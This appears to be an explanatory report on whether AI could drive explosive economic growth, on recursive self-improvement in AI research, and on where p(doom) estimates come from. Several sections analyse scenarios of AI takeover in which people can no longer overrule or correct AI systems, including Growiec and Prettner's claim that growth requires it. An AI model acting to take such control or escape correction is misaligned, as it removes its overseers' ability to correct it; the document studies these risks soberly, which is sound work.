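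However, such tests could give very little warning. In Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything and one that never will grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years, so steady growth today is consistent with both.

### Replies to the weak-links argument

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity and assume that AI can handle increasingly complex ones over time. If there is a most complex task, AI eventually reaches it and no weak links remain for people. If complexity has no upper limit, some work may always be left over. Their scenarios range from business as usual to full automation within five years. The two sides would have to show whether such a limit exists, but we can't tell from the past because no machine has come near one.

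Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, review the arguments for explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times faster than today's. The scale of an AI workforce could restore increasing returns, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output. That workforce could also expand quickly, and a lot of automation might happen within a short period. They examine nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and find that none decisively rules out explosive growth. But they caution against high confidence in it, partly because land, energy and capital may be hard to accumulate quickly.

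Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to Jones and Tonetti's assumption that new ideas make machines better at every task at the same rate. Coey argues that a task holding back the whole economy would offer enormous profits to anyone who automated it, so research would concentrate there. This is a serious objection because the model assumes that weak links disappear only as fast as general progress allows. But strong incentives don't guarantee success. People have wanted cheaper childcare and construction for a long time without getting it.

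Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a separate input that firms can accumulate. This would relieve the shortage of labour only if digital workers could do the tasks that machines can't do yet. Otherwise they would add to an input that is already plentiful.

According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues allows a growth singularity despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects robots to match typical workers by around 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. He accepts that weak links such as energy will remain, but thinks they will mostly not be human labour. His forecast rests largely on extending recent progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones. If he's right about the robots, we could infer little about people's place in the economy from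 Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, but a shortage of energy or materials could still keep growth well below 30%.

### Does explosive growth require AI to take over?

Growiec and Prettner make the more drastic claim that explosive growth requires AI takeover, meaning that AI makes the most relevant decisions and people can no longer interfere. In their view, production depends on managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies. If people keep making these decisions, they will be too slow and will hold back everything else.

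Part of this is plausible. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If a project takes nine hours of computing and one hour of human decisions, infinitely fast computers can make it at most ten times faster. A firm that also automates the hour of human decisions will beat one that doesn't, and Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push every firm to do so.

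But this shows at most that people would have to let AI make decisions, not that they would have to give up the power to take those decisions back. Shareholders leave almost everything to managers and can still dismiss them, and keeping a veto takes no time unless someone uses it. Growiec and Prettner argue separately that the loss of control would be irreversible, because AI's abilities would grow so much faster than people's. That may be true, but explosive growth doesn't depend on the loss being irreversible.

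Decisions that need a person also don't have to increase in proportion to output. One decision on safety standards can apply to ten factories or ten thousand, because instructions can be copied. At 30% annual growth, the economy doubles every 2.6 years, which is slow enough for people to approve a yearly budget or the site of a large power plant. Human approval would limit growth much more if the economy doubled every few days.

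A long boom is possible even if people remain a bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would multiply by 3.6 if machines became infinitely productive at tasks worth 95% of GDP and people still did the rest. Spread over twenty years, that increase would add more than six percentage points to annual growth.

If the claim is false, growth could be very fast while people can still overrule the machines. Growiec and Prettner accept that transformative AI without takeover would speed up growth somewhat. Yet their welfare calculation sets growth at 1.75% without takeover and 5–40% after it, which attributes the whole acceleration to takeover. If an economy under human control could grow by 10% a year, a takeover that raised growth to 30% would add much less welfare, and a planner should accept less risk for it. If the claim is true, however, keeping people in charge means giving up explosive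 growth, and every firm or government that tries to do so will be under pressure from rivals that don't.

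## Can AI research speed itself up without more hardware?

AI laboratories improve their algorithms much faster than the 1.5% a year that Growiec and colleagues assume for technology. By a common estimate, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year, or a hundredfold in a little over four years. People have done most of the research behind these gains. If AI did it instead, better algorithms would let existing chips run more and better AI researchers, which could then improve the algorithms further.

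In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them.

### The production of ideas

Cunningham and colleagues start from a growth model that Jones published in 1995. For AI, the formula is

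growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency, which is what the laboratories mean by software and is much narrower than the S of the hardware–software model. R is research input. The exponent λ determines how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. With λ = 0.6, doubling research input speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β determines how much harder further progress becomes as S grows. With β = 0.5, progress slows by 29% each time S doubles, unless research input grows. In industries from farming to semiconductors, β is positive, so steady progress has required more and more research.

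Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If new algorithms halve the computing power each AI researcher needs, the lab can run twice as many, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time only if λ/β exceeds 1.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the laboratory needs 78% more research input after each doubling of S to keep S growing at the same rate. The doubling provides 100% more, so growth speeds up by about 7%. With β = 0.75, the laboratory needs 138% more input but still gets only 100% more, so growth slows by about 10%. The table starts each case at S = 1, with S tripling per year.

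| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Change in growth rate per doubling of S | +7% | 0 | −10% |
| S after 5 years | 2,900 | 243 | 55 |
| S after 10 years | infinite since year 9 | 59,000 | 660 |

Nothing real becomes infinite, of course. The exponents would change well before then, as algorithms came near whatever limits they have.

Progress can be fast even when λ/β is below 1. If automation initially gave a laboratory ten times its old research input, growth would quadruple at once, whatever β is. Even with β = 0.75, growth wouldn't fall back to its old pace until S had risen 10,000-fold. That rise would take four and a half years, compared with more than eight at the old pace. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress keeps accelerating, but a large one-time jump in research input could matter more over the first few years.

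Speeding up AI research without more hardware depends on dividing the work among many more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by the economist Philip Trammell, argues that the usual models neglect the limits on dividing it. A thousand extra AI researchers are of little use to a project whose steps have to happen in order.

### What past progress implies

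λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. When algorithms improve at a steady pace, research input must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. If both triple every year, the ratio is 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures research effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably grown faster than research effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort in three subfields of AI, which would be enough for acceleration.

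But counting only people makes the ratio too high. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers doubled, the ratio would seem to be 1.6. But those researchers also had far more computing power for experiments each year, and some of the progress came from that. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the growth of all research inputs, weighted by spending. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about threefold, so they assume that total research input tripled. Algorithmic efficiency also tripled, so they get a ratio of 1, exactly on the border.

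### How fast algorithms and hardware improve

Because algorithmic efficiency can't be observed directly, researchers usually infer it from the improvement in models that extra computing power doesn't explain, and their estimates depend on what they hold fixed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a gain of about 1.6× a year for models of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated 3× a year for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds 3×, based on the falling price of running openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

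Estimates that include later stages of training tend to be higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite one of 3.5× and another of 10×, the second from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The paper looks at how little compute each new model needs to match an earlier model's ability.

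All of these estimates come from people outside the AI developers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed about 4× a year in 2025. The table's last column gives the ratio each figure would imply if research input tripled every year.

| Source | What improves | Gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training at fixed size and data | 1.6× | 0.4 |
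| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× | 1.0 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models | 3× | 1.0 |
| Amodei (developer) | Not specified | 4× | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10× | 2.1 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60× | 3.7 |

The range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. MIRI's figure seems the least suited here, because a follower can copy what the leader has found, while an AI at the frontier would have nobody to copy. Gundlach's is too narrow, since AI researchers could also work on better data and larger models. But even the range from 3× to 10× moves λ/β from the threshold to twice the threshold.

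Estimates of hardware growth vary less. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4–5× a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. They estimate that the world's supply of AI chips is growing 3.3× a year. Epoch AI more recently found that computing capacity grew 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists spending growth of 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI.

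If training compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, hardware accounts for nearly 60% of the combined growth. Without more hardware, AI research would therefore have to improve algorithms more than twice as fast as now to keep overall progress at its present rate. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that hardware contributes half of the growth.

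### Experiments need computers too

AI researchers test ideas by training models, often hundreds of small ones for each large one. On fixed hardware, they can't run many more tests however clever they become. Whether this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour. More careful thinking might replace some experiments, by identifying the few worth running or by learning more from small ones. If thinking can't replace experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

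Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what acceleration requires in each case, assuming that AI fully replaces human researchers and that only algorithms improve. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for acceleration | With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ/β above 1 | Accelerates |
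| Exactly 1 | λ/β × labour's weight above 1 | Accelerates if labour's weight is above 83% |
| Below 1 | β below 0 | Slows down |

The last condition is very hard to meet. A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could already have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they infer the elasticity from how much the firms' compute per employee rose. With raw computing power as the input, the estimate is 2.58, far above 1.

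The other specification replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment got more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power got cheaper. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

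Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which specification is right, and the data don't show which is. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based this on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which helps explain its very close fit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The elasticities would be the same for any constant ratio, but nobody knows whether the ratio was constant.

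The higher estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different method, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the new estimate is below 1 instead of above it, though within the margin of error.

Ho and Whitfill conclude in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. A cheaper option could be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the computers.

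An elasticity below 1 would still leave room for a large burst of progress. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a formula that corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83, the same value that Growiec and colleagues chose for hardware and software. At that elasticity, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If this speed-up happened at once, with β = 0.5 and algorithmic efficiency previously tripling every year, algorithms would become 900 times as efficient before progress slowed to its old pace. This would take less than two years, compared with more than six without the speed-up. Most people would probably call that an explosion, even though the gain is finite.

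### Algorithms that need scale

Hardware may also limit the value of the ideas themselves. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations of that period from small models and measured the loss in efficiency. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others that they found in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

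They attribute much of the difference to algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how this can be mistaken for a steady flow of inventions. A new design's lead over the old one can keep growing as computers get bigger, even if nobody invents anything else. If the computers had stayed the same size, the lead would have stopped growing.

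Past gains could therefore exaggerate what AI researchers would achieve on existing hardware. But laboratories expected ever larger computers, so they had good reason to look for algorithms suited to those machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers limited to fixed hardware would look for different algorithms, as academics with small budgets already do to some extent. How much they would find is unknown, because no leading laboratory has had to try.

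### Tasks that only people can do

The condition on λ/β also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops this assumption and treats research tasks as complements, much like the weak links in the wider economy. Better technology then has to let each chip do more of the tasks that AI can already handle and also reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. Research accelerates only if both effects are strong enough.

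If the human share stopped shrinking, the tasks left to people would eventually limit the speed of research. The model leaves out limits on experiments, so meeting its condition isn't enough if computing power is also a bottleneck.

### Feedback through chips and the economy

If AI can also design better chips, software progress that would slow down by itself may still accelerate. In a simple model, AI does the research in both software and chip design, and its research input is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Progress accelerates if the two fields' values of λ/β add up to more than 1. For example, software with a ratio of 0.8 and chip design with a ratio of 0.3 would each slow down alone, but together they would accelerate because their ratios add up to 1.1.

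Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, develop a general model with many sectors, where research in each can make research in the others more productive. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

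The simulation includes the economic loop, so its result is not a forecast for software alone. It also assumes that software research is fully automated at the start, so the six years don't include the time needed to reach that point. The result does show that AI wouldn't have to take over much of the rest of the economy first.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration alone, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The loops considered most likely to work are also the slowest, since a new algorithm can spread in days and a chip factory takes years to build. They can also meet political resistance. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American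 data centre projects, according to an *Economist* report cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

### Are the present loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Historically, a model has needed about 15% more training compute, or 15% better algorithms, to score one point higher. If λ/β is 1, research input must also rise by 15% for the next point to come as quickly as the last. So the loop sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

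One estimate of how close this is compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with the later Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. That is a compound gain of 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

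Cunningham and colleagues stress that the inputs are very uncertain, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. The rows below the first show simple arithmetic using other figures they report or similarly plausible assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| AI doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
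| Labour is only a third of research input | 15% | 3% |
| Algorithms improve 10× a year, not 3× | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 19% |

The second and third rows seem well founded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they point out that research speeds up by less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments still need computers. A survey of technical workers by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4–2×. The last row is an extreme case, but the average could hide a recent increase. AI became useful to researchers mostly towards the end of the period, so the latest point may have added much more than 9%.

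Developers report the most dramatic signs of acceleration. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Neither figure measures research progress, because more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms and OpenAI's figure describes an input. If research input is growing much faster than before and algorithms aren't yet improving faster, λ/β is lower than the calculation assumes.

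The independent evidence is more modest. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing a very high level of effort on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is a large increase, but the data cover only one company's programmers.

METR tested AI agents more directly on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each further 1% gain. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimized version and up to $10,000 each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.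 People's returns to extra spending fell much more slowly. If this holds for AI research in general, running more copies of today's agents would soon stop helping, and acceleration would have to come from better agents.

AI may also speed up only some kinds of research. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if it made that process free, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new designs that take a long time to test. Progress could therefore come in a spurt that ends when the easily checked improvements run out.

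For the same reason, AI could get rapidly better at AI research and mathematics without getting much better at running a hospital or repairing a roof. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a general one. It could still spread to other kinds of work, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new jobs from very little data. Until then, an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could leave economic growth close to its present rate.

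## Where do p(doom) figures come from, and how reliable are they?

If AI speeds up its own development, people will have less time to make it safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progresses slowly. The survey defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

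Every published p(doom) is a judgement. The figures come from individuals, surveys of researchers and forecasting exercises, and they often refer to different events.

### Statements by individuals

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). His estimate made headlines in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that the estimate didn't seem unreasonable. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

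Such figures change easily as people repeat them. The newspaper's summary of its own article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) warns readers against taking Hubinger's figure at face value. It quotes him correctly but then describes the figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030.

The event being estimated can also change. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of extinction at only about 20%, but the press reported a 50% chance of "doom". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very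 near term. This is a shorter horizon than in his 2023 estimate, and he gave no probability.

Growiec and Prettner list Hinton's p(doom) as about 50%. In 2024 he said that his own impression was above 50%, but that he would say 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. An economist could reasonably use either figure, though the first is at least two and a half times the second.

Other figures are conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Growiec and Prettner attribute a figure above 95% to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues in a book with Nate Soares that everyone dies if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The argument doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build it.

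Collections of such statements are weak evidence of what a typical researcher thinks. In one series of interviews, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit behind the series, found interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Growiec and Prettner took their list from the website of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. Even if all the quotations are accurate, such lists leave out people who have never thought of a number.

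### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, avoids this problem by inviting everyone who recently published in leading AI conferences or journals to take its survey. In 2023 it asked three groups of respondents different versions of the extinction question.

| What AI might cause, as asked in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
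| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The researchers still rated it as more probable, as did respondents to the 2022 survey. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

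Answers to another question seem wrong in the opposite direction. It asked respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, "e.g. human extinction". That assumption should raise the probability of catastrophe, and "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction, yet the mean for that outcome was only 9%. Dividing the total among several outcomes may have reminded people of the alternatives.

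AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that the 25th percentile was 1%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so an outsider has no expert consensus to defer to.

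The doubling of the median since 2023 exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

However, the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published. In the same survey, 34% of researchers said they would feel most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of those in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different people different questions, but researchers' views on extinction may also have shifted.

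### Forecasters

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the risk of extinction and tried to change each other's minds. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. Their median probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the experts' was roughly ten times higher. Individual answers varied far more, with the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranging from less than one in a million to 37%.

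Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% in March 2026. According to Growiec and Prettner, AI accounted for about three percentage points of this. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 estimated the total risk at one in six, with AI contributing 10 percentage points. Ord's estimate covers any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including a collapse from which humanity never recovers, but Growiec and Prettner describe it as a risk of extinction by 2100.

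| Source | Event | Horizon | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Next decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or slowdown | 70% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Future irreversibly messed up | Ten years after powerful AI | Someone builds powerful AI | 50% |
| AI Impacts, asked in 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | None | Median 10% |
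| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
| Metaculus, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | 2100 | None | About 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid AI progress | Median 2% or 10% |

The last event is much less severe than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a process that wrecks global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. But the survey's definition excludes a future in which AI permanently takes control and nobody dies, which would count as doom under AI Impacts' definition.

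*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses an even lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. The 272 experts in that study gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A p(doom) based on those answers would be far too high.

We would need the probability of rapid progress to combine the conditional 2% and 10% into one overall figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* gives the closest figure for the same panel of experts. The average expert thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected the wording after readers objected. If every panellist gave rapid progress no chance but was certain that 23% of their colleagues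 would mistake a slow world for a rapid one, the answer would still be 23%.

### The four steps to doom

Growiec and Prettner call the published figures "guesstimates" and break p(doom) into four steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

- p₁: transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: it takes over, so that people can no longer interfere with the most important decisions.
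- p₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct it if they later turn out to be wrong.

One path to doom goes through arrival, takeover and bad goals, with probability p₁p₂p₃. The other goes through arrival, takeover, good goals and a failure to correct them later, with probability p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. Adding the two gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂[p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄]

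The probability of explosive growth with human survival is p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), because this outcome requires an AI that has good goals and stays correctable to take over. The table applies these formulas to several of Growiec and Prettner's examples.

| p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Explosive growth and survival | No takeover, or no transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% | 75% |
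| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% | 70% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 15% | 37% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | 1.6% | 98% |

The first and third rows both have a p(doom) between 15% and 20%, but the chance of a boom is 6% in the first and 65% in the third. A planner who knew only that p(doom) was in that range could not tell how likely great wealth was.

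Growiec and Prettner chose these values to reproduce totals that well-known people have published. The third row, for example, fits Elon Musk's 10–20%. But they say that the components are illustrations and that readers shouldn't attribute them to anyone. As far as they know, nobody has yet asked experts for all four.

In 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio explained his p(doom) estimate of about 20%. Among other inputs, he gave AI a 50% chance of reaching human-level ability within a decade, and then a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Growiec and Prettner's tree leaves out people who misuse AI, so Bengio's figure doesn't fit it exactly. For the same reason, the tree should give a lower probability than the broad question in the AI Impacts survey.

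Growiec and Prettner call the first row "radical agnosticism", but assigning 50% to every step is less neutral than it sounds, because the result depends on how many steps the author distinguishes. Someone equally agnostic could split the arrival of transformative AI into two steps, AI that can think well enough and robots that can act well enough. With 50% for each, p(doom) falls from 19% to 9%. Adding a further way for a friendly AI to fail, also at 50%, would instead raise it from 19% to 22%.

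The tree's p(doom) also depends on what counts as disempowerment. In the tree's best outcome, a benevolent AI has taken over permanently and people can't interfere. Growiec and Prettner count this as a success, but some survey respondents might call it severe and permanent disempowerment. Under that definition, every takeover counts as doom and p(doom) is p₁p₂. The third row then gives 80% instead of 15%, although the predictions about what will happen are the same.

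### What could justify a number?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) that no available method supports estimates of p(doom). The most familiar method uses past frequencies. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of millions of similar drivers, but we have no record of any species building machines more capable than itself. Extinctions of other animals are a poor substitute, because nobody can say which of them resemble the arrival of AI.

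Theory can sometimes give a probability when there is no record of past cases. Astronomers, for example, can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit Earth from its orbit and the laws of motion. No comparable laws describe how an advanced AI would behave or how governments would respond to it. The four-step tree follows probability theory correctly, but someone still has to supply its four inputs.

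The remaining basis for p(doom) figures is judgement. People trust some forecasters' judgement because those forecasters have done well on many earlier questions, mostly about elections, wars and prices over months or a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor see no good reason to expect that skill to carry over to a unique event decades away.

Their argument applies to low figures as much as high ones. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk below 0.01%, but he has no more data on extinction than Yudkowsky does. So even if the published numbers are guesses, that doesn't show that the risk is small.

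### Who answers, and what they have heard

AI Impacts received replies from about 10% of the people it contacted for its latest survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the 2023 survey may have been biased toward alarmism. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These criticisms are compatible, since someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also be more afraid of it.

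AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the organization's survey approach is. In 2023, AI Impacts checked response rates among the researchers it invited and found that they were similar for most groups. This is reassuring about the characteristics it could observe, but worried researchers in every group may still have been more willing to answer.

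The latest survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at those companies. If people who expect faster growth also tend to expect more danger, a more representative sample would have given a higher p(doom).

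Who is surveyed can greatly affect the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, who answered an adapted version of the 2023 question before the talks began. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains much of the difference, though the question was also worded slightly differently and asked more than two years later. In a February 2026 survey of people attending a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety, the median was 25%.

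An average also leaves out anyone who thinks no number is justified. The newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts for the probability that AI causes extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors gave answers of 60–80%, others gave low answers, and a further group said that too little is known to estimate it. That last group's view may be the best supported.

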